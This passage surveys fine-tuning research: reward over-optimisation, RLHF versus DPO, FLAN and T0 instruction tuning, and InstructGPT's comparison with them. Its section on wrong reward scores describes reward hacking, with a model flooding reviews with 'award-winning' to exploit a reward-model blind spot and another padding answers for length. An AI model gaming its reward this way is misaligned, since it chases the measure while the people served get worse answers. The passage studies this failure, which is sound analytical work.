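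Training a model on unfamiliar answers can also damage what it already knows. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which models forgot earlier tasks roughly in proportion to how far training had moved them from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved them less than SFT, and so caused less forgetting. The researchers traced this to training on the model's own answers. Whether the training also lowered the probability of wrong answers made no discernible difference.

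### When the scores are wrong

If the reward model overrates an answer by e, the optimum multiplies that answer's odds against the others by exp(e/β). An error of 1 multiplies them by 2.7 at β = 1, by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

Suppose the model very occasionally, one time in a thousand, writes a review that repeats "award-winning" in every line. People would give it 0, but the reward model has a blind spot and gives it 4. (The award paragraph's starting probability drops to 59.9% to make room.)

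| Setting | Share of "award-winning" reviews | Average score from the reward model | Average score people would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 2% | 1.14 | 1.04 |
| β = 0.5 | 26% | 2.23 | 1.17 |
| β = 0.25 | 97% | 3.93 | 0.07 |

In over-optimisation, a language model's answers improve at first and then collapse as training continues, while the reward model's score keeps rising. Lambert reports a test in which Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a language model against one of the two reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other.

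Errors in a reward model can look less silly than this one. In Zhao's example, judges prefer detailed answers because the short ones leave out important qualifications. The reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model then pads its answers.

SFT doesn't amplify mistakes in this way. If five in a hundred demonstrations are bad, training pushes the model towards giving bad answers 5% of the time, and training harder on the same demonstrations doesn't raise that rate to 97%.

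### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything

RLHF and DPO can learn from the same comparisons, but RLHF takes more computation. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions RLHF produces the same model as likelihood training such as DPO, which directly makes the observed choices as probable as possible.

The proof assumes that training finds the exact optimum, and that the reward model and the language model can express the same set of scores. The version with a reference model also assumes that the language model can represent the optimum. The result holds for any number of comparisons. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and generating more answers with the language model adds no new human judgements.

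A method called SPIN treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues also proved that in a simplified, linear version of SPIN, the average update is exactly the same as in SFT. Raising the probability of the demonstration already lowers the probability of all other answers, so the rejected answers add nothing. In this setting, at least, a rejected answer is informative only if someone has judged it.

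In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, however, reinforcement-style training did better. They first trained small models to summarise posts by running DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. They then trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. For each post, they generated 25 new summaries with the language model, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on that pair. With GPT-4o as judge, this "online" training had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 points higher across the amounts of comparison data they tested.

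Online training's lead does not seem to come from training on more posts or from a wider range of comparisons. Nearly tripling the number of posts for online training barely improved the results, and online training still helped when all the summaries in the comparisons came from one model.

Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, for models as well as people. Learning a simple reward model first narrows the search to language models that would score well under such a reward model, whereas DPO has to search among all possible language models. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked good summaries about as well as one of equal size to the language model.

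They tested the idea on two tasks where judging a summary should be about as hard as writing one. Online training added at most about 1 point on the first task, writing two-word summaries. It added nothing on the other, where the score was the overlap with a particular human-written summary, so a judge would have to know that summary and could copy it out.

These results fit the explanation well, but they all come from summarisation. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against its rivals. They also assume the Bradley–Terry model for most of the paper, though they acknowledge that this assumption isn't reasonable when comparisons come from many people.

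The equivalence is between two ways of using comparisons, not between comparisons and demonstrations. Lambert writes that DPO did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several studies, but that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the starting model and the data.

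## What training on research tasks achieved: FLAN and T0

A model trained on demonstrations learns to answer requests like the ones it has seen. Two groups ran large tests of whether such a model also gets better at other kinds of request, and published them within about a month of each other in autumn 2021. Both trained a model on some types of task from academic instruction datasets and tested it on others.

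### How Google built FLAN

Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment. For each dataset they wrote ten templates by hand. They used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset so that the largest would not dominate. Training on these examples took about 60 hours on a 128-core machine and used less than 2% as many steps as the base model's original training.

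To test a cluster, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on the other clusters, so "FLAN" is several models. They also removed clusters too similar to the one they were testing. One of the test clusters was natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" follows from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". Recognising paraphrases is a related skill, so they also left paraphrase data out of the training for the copy they tested on NLI.

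When a question had a fixed set of answers, FLAN's prompt listed them. Without the list, a model might divide the probability of a positive answer among "yes", "correct" and "that's right", and "no" could then be the most probable answer.

On the IMDB film reviews, the base model chose the right label 76.9% of the time and FLAN 94.1%, although this version of FLAN had trained on no sentiment data. A smaller model trained specifically for the task scored 95.5%. On French-to-English translation, the base model scored 7.2 and FLAN 35.5 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. But the base model reached 34.7 when the prompt included five worked examples. It could already translate French, and instruction tuning mostly removed the need for examples.

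In its best-known result, FLAN beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had examples in its prompt. It also beat GPT-3 on ten datasets when only GPT-3 had examples. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used whichever template scored best on development data, a separate set of labelled questions. A user with a new task has no such data. The choice of template can matter a lot. On CommitmentBank, a small NLI dataset, FLAN scored 83.9% with the chosen template but averaged 64.1% across all of them. Both scores were above GPT-3's 46.4%.

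GPT-3's published scores may have had the same advantage. Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten prompts for RTE, another NLI dataset, where guessing scores about 50%. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, lower than the published 63.5%. The other nine had a median score of 53%.

### What FLAN's gains depended on

Task variety had the clearest effect. Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except the sentiment cluster, which made little difference, and it had not levelled off at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised performance by almost 10% on average. Using more templates per dataset made almost no difference, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten for each dataset to stop the model from overfitting to particular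 wordings.

The FLAN paper also tested whether the instructions were necessary, since training on many tasks might have been enough. Some models were trained on only inputs and outputs, and others on inputs labelled with the task and dataset, such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French".

| Training prompts | Test prompts | NLI | Reading comprehension | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
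| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

Models trained without instructions did much worse on average. The 18-point drop for bare inputs overstates the value of instructions, because that model's test prompts contained instructions but its training prompts did not. The last row is a fairer comparison because its training and test prompts had the same form, and it shows a gap of eight points. The high NLI score in that row comes largely from CommitmentBank, which had only 56 test questions.

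Instruction tuning helped only the larger of the five model sizes that Wei and colleagues tested. The models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved substantially on held-out tasks, but those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use all of a small model's capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

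Instruction tuning also failed to help with some tasks. FLAN beat its base model on only three of the seven tests that asked the model to finish a sentence or passage. An instruction adds little to these tasks because a base model already continues text. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation, the score fell from 57.0% to 56.4%.

### T0 and its crowd of prompt writers

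Sanh and colleagues, a large collaboration of universities and companies, built T0 to test whether a much smaller model could generalise in the same way, and whether varied prompts would make it less sensitive to wording. They used T5, an encoder-decoder with 11 billion parameters, in which one part of the network processes the input and another generates the output. T5 had first been trained to fill in gaps in text, and then given some ordinary next-token training.

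The researchers gathered the instructions through an open call. Thirty-six people from 24 institutions in eight countries contributed to P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, which had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper appeared. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should be able to understand the prompt. Contributors were free to be creative, and one prompt for recognising duplicate questions is written as if by an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two posts can be merged.

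T0 trained on only part of this collection. Sanh and colleagues held out four types of task:

- natural language inference
- coreference resolution, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to
- choosing the best ending for a sentence or story
- deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization", which introduced T0, excluded four types of task from training and used them for testing. Natural language inference (NLI) was one of them, partly because people can do it without being taught. A single T0 model was tested on all four, whereas FLAN trained a separate model for each type of task it held out.

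T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, despite being about 16 times smaller. For each dataset, the researchers reported the median score over all the prompts rather than the best score, because the median is closer to what somebody writing a single prompt could expect. They also used scores on the training tasks to choose which saved copy of the model to test, so that no held-out labels could influence the choice.

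The two failures were HellaSwag and Winogrande, both of which involve completing text. Removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median score on HellaSwag from 33.7% to 57.9%, but made little difference on Winogrande.

Sanh and colleagues varied the number of training prompts per dataset to study the effect of wording. One prompt was enough to raise scores on held-out tasks substantially, but it did not reliably make the model less sensitive to phrasing. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of 11 datasets and narrowed the spread of scores across prompts on 7. Adding prompts that reversed the task or changed it in other ways, for an average of about eight, raised the median on 9 and narrowed the spread on 8. Training on more datasets also raised medians, but usually didn't narrow the spread.

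More prompts helped T0 but not FLAN, and training on research tasks improved a 3-billion-parameter T0 but made FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model worse. Sanh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons, T5's gap-filling pretraining and the greater variety of the P3 prompts, but tested neither. Later work counts against the idea that small models lack the capacity to learn many tasks. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 models of several sizes on up to 1,836 tasks, and on a held-out benchmark all but the smallest were still improving at the top of that range.

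### Combining the collections

The Flan Collection, which Longpre and colleagues described in 2023, merged FLAN's data with the P3 and Super-Natural Instructions datasets and added some dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks. Some prompts contained only an instruction, some included worked examples, and some were paired with answers that set out the reasoning step by step (chain of thought).

They compared the collections by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5 model on each. They tested each trained model on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which an earlier large model had done worse than people. In each cell below, the first score is for prompts without examples and the second for prompts with them.

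| Training data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Flan Collection | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| The same, without worked examples | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |
| The same, without chain of thought | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
| The same, without reversed tasks | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| The same, without balancing the sources | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| FLAN's original data | 41.4 / 34.8 | 28.1 / 28.3 |
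| P3, all datasets | 46.1 / 34.1 | 26.0 / 30.8 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 / 31.1 | 10.4 / 15.6 |

The new collection gave the best results in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, BIG-Bench Hard without examples in the prompt, it scored 1.9 points below FLAN's original data. Its advantage is largest when the prompt contains examples, which is unsurprising because the older collections mostly trained models for prompts without them.

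Training on a mix of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improved performance on both, although Longpre and colleagues had expected a trade-off. Making just 5% of the training prompts few-shot could dramatically improve zero-shot performance, and making at least 10% zero-shot helped few-shot performance. Removing reversed tasks, such as writing a question to fit an answer, lowered the MMLU score by nearly nine points but barely changed scores on tasks from the training data. Practice on reversed tasks apparently helps a model more with unfamiliar tasks than with familiar ones.

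As the number of training tasks grew, scores on tasks from the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, while MMLU scores kept rising. A developer who needs one model for a few known jobs may therefore want a narrower mixture than a developer who can't predict what users will ask. The broad mixture was still a good starting point for further training on a single task, since T5 models first trained on the Flan Collection learned individual tasks faster and reached higher scores than plain T5.

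MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are held out in a weaker sense than FLAN's clusters were. Neither was in the training data, but the data did include other question-answering datasets. A good MMLU score therefore shows that the model can handle new questions, but gives much less evidence that it can handle new types of task.

### Do models learn what an instruction means?

The obvious explanation for these gains is that the models learned to understand instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this by giving models bad instructions as well as good ones. They wrote more than 30 templates for NLI. Some contained the right question, some a different question, and some an irrelevant remark.

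Their most striking result concerns T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets but still no NLI. T0++ was right 78% of the time on RTE when the prompt asked whether "we are justified in saying" the second sentence, given the first. It also scored 78% when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?" instead. The sentences were all grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7%. T0++ still scored 72% when the prompt had no question at all, only a complaint about inflections in Middle English between the two sentences.

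When whole groups of templates were compared, rather than individual ones, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any kind of bad one. Proper instructions helped the 11-billion-parameter T0 more than irrelevant remarks or wildly wrong questions did, but not more than questions that were only somewhat wrong, such as whether the second sentence was a paraphrase. For the 3-billion-parameter version, neither wrong questions nor irrelevant remarks made a significant difference. Among these models, sensitivity to meaning therefore seemed to grow with size and the number of training datasets. Size alone did not produce this sensitivity in GPT-3, which was far larger but had no instruction tuning. When its prompt included 16 labelled examples, irrelevant remarks and wrong questions worked about as well as proper instructions.

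The permitted answers affected T0's learning more than the question did. When Webson and Pavlick gave the smaller T0 a few labelled examples, it learned much faster from a pointless question answered with "yes" or "no" (does the paragraph start with "the"?) than from a sensible question answered with "cat" or "dog". One would expect people to do the opposite. Two sentences followed by a yes-or-no choice may already suggest the task, which could explain the result. The rest of the prompt must still have had some effect, because some bad templates lowered the models' scores.

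Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during training instead. They used Super-Natural Instructions, in which each task has a written definition. For classification tasks, they cut the definition down to a list of labels. For example, the definition of a task that asks which of two sentences makes a story incoherent became "Label: 1. Label: 2." For most other tasks, they deleted the definition. A T5 model with 770 million parameters did almost as well on new tasks after training on these stripped prompts as after training on the originals.

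They then tested how much of the improvement came from learning which answers were allowed. Before instruction tuning, the model gave a permitted label 27% of the time and the correct one 13% of the time. After training on one example per task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time and the correct one 43% of the time. Random guessing among the permitted labels scored 42.6%, so the model had learned which labels were allowed but nothing measurable about which one was correct. Training on 200 examples per task raised its accuracy to 52%, so the additional examples did teach it something about choosing the correct label.

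This seems to contradict Wei and colleagues, who found that removing instructions greatly reduced performance, but differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict. Kung and Peng's prompts included two worked examples, from which a model could work out the task, and their models saw the same kind of prompt in training and testing. FLAN's bare-input model had neither advantage. Its score also fell most on questions answered from memory, by 31 points, and least on NLI, which has few possible answers, by six points.

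The examples can't be the whole explanation, however. Kung and Peng also retrained the 3-billion-parameter T0 with stripped prompts and no worked examples, and it scored 60.7, compared with 61.9 with full prompts. But T0's tests only require choosing from a list, so they are poorly suited to measuring the benefit of understanding an instruction. When the researchers gave label-only or empty definitions to Alpaca, a model trained on more varied instructions, its score fell by 3 points on classification tasks and by nearly 10 on tasks that required writing.

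Kung and Peng did not test any model larger than 7 billion parameters or any trained with RLHF. They also noted that base models may already understand instructions to some degree, which their experiments would not detect.

### Newer models and instructions that go against habit

Recent experiments on training data give similar results but are hard to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words in the instructions used to train Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1 models. For example, "Translate the sentence into French" became "Translate sentence French". The 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 66.0% on MMLU after training only on damaged instructions and 65.8% after training on clean ones.

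But the base model also scored 65.8%, so instruction tuning of either kind had almost no effect on this test. On BIG-Bench Hard, the same model scored 63.0% after clean training and 66.2% when all the instructions were noisy, but scores at intermediate noise levels rose and fell with no clear pattern. The study is good evidence that developers needn't worry much about typing errors in their data. It doesn't help much in judging whether models learn what instructions mean, since people can usually understand a misspelled instruction too.

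A better test is to ask a model for something it would not do by habit. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment, or to double the answer to a sum. They counted only questions that the model got right under normal instructions, so that mistakes made out of ignorance would not count as following the instruction.

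The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, still picked the correct option on 95.7% of the reading questions when told to choose a wrong one. The 27-billion-parameter model did so on 4.2%. On two sets of science questions, the rate fell from 80% and 71% to about 1%. The one clear exception to the trend was a set of arithmetic problems on which the largest model more often failed to double the answer than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

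This is much stronger evidence of understanding than a high benchmark score, because a model can't follow such an instruction by guessing the usual task. It also fits the T0 results, in which larger models were more sensitive to meaning. But the Qwen models had been through their developer's full training process, so the experiment doesn't show whether instruction tuning or a later stage produced the ability.

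Habits from training can still keep a model from following instructions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of instructions that conflict with the usual conventions of fine-tuning data. One instruction is to answer ten questions, exactly five of them correctly, and another is to give advice without lists or multiple paragraphs. Demonstrations rarely contain deliberate mistakes, and annotators usually have to structure the advice they write.

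Some models also still have trouble giving answers in the required form. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same MMLU questions and options with different labels, and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. The average score was 63.1% when the labels were 1 to 4, 42.2% with A to D and 32.6% with Roman numerals.

Much of this gap reflects the scoring, which accepted only an exact match. One Phi-3 model scored 63.6% with numbers and 0% with letters, but changing the labels can't have erased all its knowledge. A person reading its replies might have found them usable. Format mattered much less for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and OLMo 2 models, whose scores differed by only about one point between their best and worst formats. Instructions did help, since removing them lowered the average score with Roman numerals by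 a further 11 points.

Together, these experiments suggest that learning the expected form of an answer explains a large part of the early gains, especially for small models on multiple-choice tests. It doesn't explain how the larger Qwen models could give wrong answers on request.

### What a held-out score measures

FLAN and T0 beat their base models on many types of task they had not been fine-tuned on, which is good evidence that training on some types of task can improve performance on others.

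The tests cover only tasks with a reference answer. In most of T0's tests, the model only chose from a list. FLAN wrote translations, but the score measured their overlap with a reference translation, not their usefulness to a reader. Wei and colleagues didn't test summarisation, because most of the articles were too long for the model's input. The instructions they used were typically a single sentence. A model could label every IMDB review correctly and still write a bad review.

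In these experiments, no users requested the answers or said whether they liked them. Longpre and colleagues deliberately left out human feedback, partly because little of it was public. They thought instruction tuning alone could also produce answers people preferred, but called it an open question how far this could go without paying people to write or rate answers. OpenAI had already asked people to judge models trained on the FLAN and T0 data.

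## FLAN and T0 against InstructGPT on real users' prompts

Ouyang and colleagues started every model in their comparison from GPT-3, so differences between base models could not explain the results. They trained one copy of the 175-billion-parameter version on FLAN's data and another on T0's. Then they asked people to compare both with InstructGPT on prompts that OpenAI's customers had written.

### The models and the judges

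FLAN's dataset had about 1.2 million examples. The T0++ version of T0's dataset had 96 million, so the researchers sampled roughly a million of them to keep the two models comparable. Neither model was trained on the same example more than once.

To decide when to stop training, the researchers saved copies of each model along the way, used InstructGPT's reward model to score each copy's answers to a separate set of prompts, and kept the copy with the highest score. For both datasets, that copy had been trained on 896,000 examples.

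The standard opponent was the SFT baseline, the copy of GPT-3 that had trained only on demonstrations, for 12,725 prompts.

The test prompts were written by OpenAI customers in the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models. None of these customers had contributed to the training data. The test set had 3,196 prompts, on average fewer than two per customer, and half were shorter than about 50 tokens. The contractors who had produced the training data rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the answers to the same prompt. For borderline cases, they were instructed to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" who was trying to help.

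| Model | Training after GPT-3 | Win rate against the SFT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 896,000 examples of research tasks | 26.8% |
| FLAN | 896,000 examples of research tasks | 29.8% |
| SFT baseline | Demonstrations for 12,725 prompts | 50% by definition |
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning | 73.4% |

These win rates have a margin of error of about two percentage points. In direct comparisons, the contractors preferred InstructGPT to FLAN 78% of the time and to T0 79% of the time, both with a margin of error of four points.

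Training on the academic data still helped somewhat. FLAN and T0 received higher ratings than plain GPT-3, and about the same ratings as GPT-3 with a well-chosen text before each prompt to make it more likely to follow instructions. Two of the researchers found that text through a competition in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3. On these prompts, the winner's hour of work therefore improved ratings about as much as training on 896,000 examples. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 85% of the time and GPT-3 with the added text 71% of the time.

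### What the customers asked for

The researchers' main explanation is that FLAN and T0 were trained on the wrong tasks. The researchers had contractors sort the customers' prompts in the reward model's data by type. The examples below are prompts the researchers invented, modelled on real ones.

| Type of request | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a Facebook advert aimed at parents |
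| Open question answering | 12.4% | Say who built the Statue of Liberty |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
| Chat | 8.4% | Play a sarcastic chatbot called Marv |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade pupil |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic somebody is being |
| Other | 3.5% | "start with where" |
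| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Give the moral of a story in the prompt |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

Academic datasets favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up only about 18% of the customers' requests, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model trained mostly to produce labels, short answers and translations had little training in writing adverts.

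Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that academic datasets contain too narrow a range of the inputs users care about. The example prompts make this plausible. The sarcasm prompt is a classification task, but it requires a score from 1 to 10 and an explanation, whereas a typical research dataset would have only the label. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues are slightly more cautious and say that the mismatch in tasks is "partly" responsible.

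The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it. If the explanation is right, FLAN should have lost by much less on classification and question answering than on creative writing. The researchers published only overall win rates for FLAN and T0, so we can't check. The shares also describe people trying out OpenAI's models in about 2021, so they are weak evidence of how people use assistants today.

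Tests on academic tasks gave the opposite result. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) compared InstructGPT with Tk-Instruct, a model trained on a large collection of academic tasks, on tasks that Tk-Instruct had not seen, and Tk-Instruct did better. InstructGPT may have seen some of the test tasks in training, since OpenAI had not released its data, but that would have helped InstructGPT. People who compared the models' answers with the reference answers broadly confirmed the automatic scores.

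So neither kind of training is better on every type of prompt. Ouyang and colleagues accepted that users sometimes want the tasks found in academic datasets, and thought the most broadly capable assistant would be trained on both kinds of data.

### How much was data and how much was method

InstructGPT differed from FLAN in both its data and its training method, so the 78% win rate alone doesn't show that preference training beats instruction tuning, although people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The SFT baseline helps separate the two effects. Like FLAN, it learned only by imitating answers, so its lead over FLAN must come from its data. InstructGPT's lead over the SFT baseline comes mainly from the change of method.

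To compare the two steps, we can turn each win rate into a gap between scores with the Bradley–Terry formula:

gap = log(win rate / (1 − win rate))

| Step | Main change | Win rate of the second model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN to SFT baseline | Data | 70.2% | 0.86 |
| T0 to SFT baseline | Data | 73.2% | 1.00 |
| SFT baseline to InstructGPT | Method | 73.4% | 1.02 |

By this measure, better data account for about half of InstructGPT's lead and preference training for the other half.

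The calculation is only rough. If the formula held exactly, the gaps would add up, so InstructGPT's score would be 1.87 above FLAN's and it would win 87% of direct comparisons. It won 78%. Against T0, the formula predicts 88%, and InstructGPT won 79%. The margins of error don't explain these differences. Even if both of FLAN's steps were two points smaller than measured, the formula would still predict 84%, while the top of the margin for the direct comparison is 82%.

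A likely reason is that the models' relative quality varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the three models are equally good on half the prompts, perhaps because those questions are easy. To produce the overall win rates, the SFT baseline must then beat FLAN on about 90% of the other half, and InstructGPT must beat the SFT baseline on about 97%. Adding those larger gaps means InstructGPT beats FLAN on almost all of the harder prompts, but on only 75% of prompts overall. The observed 78% lies between this prediction and the simple one.

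#### What the data step contains

The SFT baseline beat FLAN with less than a quarter as many training examples. Its total was about 204,000, even counting all 16 passes over its demonstrations.

It didn't do so mainly by training on customers' prompts, since contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts and customers only 1,430. Some of the contractors' prompts followed uses that people had described when they applied for access to GPT-3. Others consisted of an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets and their sentiment, and the researchers turned each of these prompts into several training examples. Half of the contractors' demonstrations for their own prompts were no longer than 18 tokens. Much of this data looks more like an academic dataset than the researchers' explanation would suggest.

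Part of the result may also come from the judges, because the same team had written the demonstrations. The SFT baseline had therefore learned what its judges considered a good answer, while FLAN had learned from labels and reference texts that other people made for other purposes. The "data" step combines more suitable tasks with answers closer to the judges' taste, and the experiment can't separate the two.

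*Self-Instruct* (2022) provides independent evidence that data matter. Its researchers trained GPT-3 on instructions and answers that GPT-3 had generated, again by imitation alone. They then wrote 252 new instructions of the kind users might give, and whoever wrote an instruction judged the answers to it. The new model beat a GPT-3 trained on T0's data by a large margin and came within 5% of an early InstructGPT model then on sale, if answers with minor flaws count as acceptable.

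These judges knew what each instruction meant, which OpenAI's contractors could only guess, but the judges also had an interest in their own method doing well. The small gap to InstructGPT is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI noted, it trained the models it sold slightly differently from those in the paper. Later InstructGPT models also did very well in the same test.

#### What the method step contains

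Preference training added new data. The reward model learned from rankings for 26,584 prompts from customers and 6,623 from contractors, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,144 prompts, all from customers. InstructGPT was therefore trained on more than 20 times as many customer prompts as the SFT baseline. Some of its lead may come from these extra prompts, which the baseline could in principle also have been trained on if contractors had written demonstrations for them.

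In fairness to preference training, this is one of its practical advantages, because demonstrations for 31,144 more prompts would have meant much more writing.

InstructGPT also started from a separate copy of GPT-3 rather than from the SFT baseline. That copy had been trained for only two passes over the demonstrations, with some ordinary web text mixed in. Training InstructGPT took about 12 times as much computation as training the SFT baseline. A cleaner experiment would have trained an SFT model from the same starting point on the same prompts.

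### Whether the contest was fair

Losing about 99% of its data probably made little difference to T0, because the reward model's scores for FLAN and T0 levelled off after about 400,000 examples. Sanh and colleagues' results also suggest that the number of datasets matters, and a sample of a million examples can still cover many datasets.

Using the reward model to choose the copies of FLAN and T0 is more likely to have helped them than harmed them, although it also looks suspicious because InstructGPT was trained to score well on that model. The reward model predicts what the contractors like, so the copies with the highest scores were the most likely to do well in the test. The researchers chose the SFT baseline in the same way.

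The prompts are a more serious problem because customers had written them for earlier versions of InstructGPT and might have stopped making requests that kept failing. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these prompts probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they ran another test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. Many of these are unfinished texts, such as a list of baby names for a boy that stops after Alfred and Theo. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before.

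The judges had also followed the researchers' guidelines when they produced training data for InstructGPT. The final evaluation changed the order of priorities, so InstructGPT was judged by a somewhat different standard from the one it was trained on, but FLAN and T0 had been trained on neither. The researchers replied that contractors who had supplied no training data reached a similar verdict on InstructGPT and GPT-3.

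Both replies are good evidence that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3, but weaker evidence about FLAN and T0, because neither test included those models. For example, new judges might have minded FLAN's short answers less if their instructions had not mentioned a customer assistant.

The researchers also tried InstructGPT on kinds of requests that were rare in its training data, which was more than 96% English. It could answer questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. When they asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote mostly in English but kept calling the frog a "groda". They chose these prompts to illustrate what the model could do and did not measure how often it succeeded.

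Together, the objections make the size of InstructGPT's lead uncertain, but they seem unlikely to reverse a preference of nearly four to one, at least for the kind of prompt OpenAI's customers were writing.

### What preference training cost

InstructGPT's training made it worse at some research tasks than the GPT-3 model it started from. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, because it comes from training the model to behave as people want. They worried that developers might avoid alignment methods that cause large losses.

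The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, first without worked examples in the prompt and then with them. SQuAD and DROP contain questions about passages of text, and DROP's questions often require arithmetic. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT baseline | RLHF alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 64.3 / 69.8 | 57.7 / 65.9 | 43.7 / 52.0 | 59.9 / 69.9 |
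| DROP | 27.5 / 35.3 | 15.8 / 35.9 | 13.1 / 27.8 | 15.2 / 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 / 79.1 | 75.3 / 74.1 | 74.3 / 75.9 | 80.7 / 82.0 |
| French to English | 38.9 / 39.9 | 36.9 / 35.1 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 34.3 / 36.8 |

RLHF alone lost more than 20 points on SQuAD and almost 15 on translation. But not all of the losses across benchmarks came from preference training, since the SFT baseline had already lost nearly 12 points on DROP without examples.

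Some of these losses may reflect style more than ability. The scores for SQuAD and DROP measure how closely the words of an answer match a short reference, such as "25 to 44" for an age group, so a model that puts the same answer in a full sentence scores lower. Worked examples show the model what form to use, and with four examples the SFT baseline did as well on DROP as GPT-3. Style can't explain all the losses, because RLHF alone remained far behind on SQuAD and translation even with examples.

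The alignment tax did not apply to every test. On the inference dataset RTE, the score without examples in the prompt rose from 56.3% for GPT-3 to 70.4% after RLHF alone.

#### A partial repair

InstructGPT did better than RLHF alone because its training also included GPT-3's original task. Each training update combined a change to raise the reward model's score with a change to improve the prediction of ordinary text from GPT-3's training data. Adding the second change doubled the training time but barely affected the contractors' preferences.

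Without worked examples, the repair recovered about four-fifths of the loss on SQuAD and two-thirds on translation, but only about a seventh on DROP. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, using their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Even a penalty 100 times the usual size did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. This is probably because the penalty only compares the models' answers to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities that those prompts rarely require. Ordinary web text exercises a much wider range of abilities.

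#### More invented facts than the SFT model

Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only what is in the prompt. In the table that OpenAI published with its announcement, the SFT models made up information even less often than InstructGPT.

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
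|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

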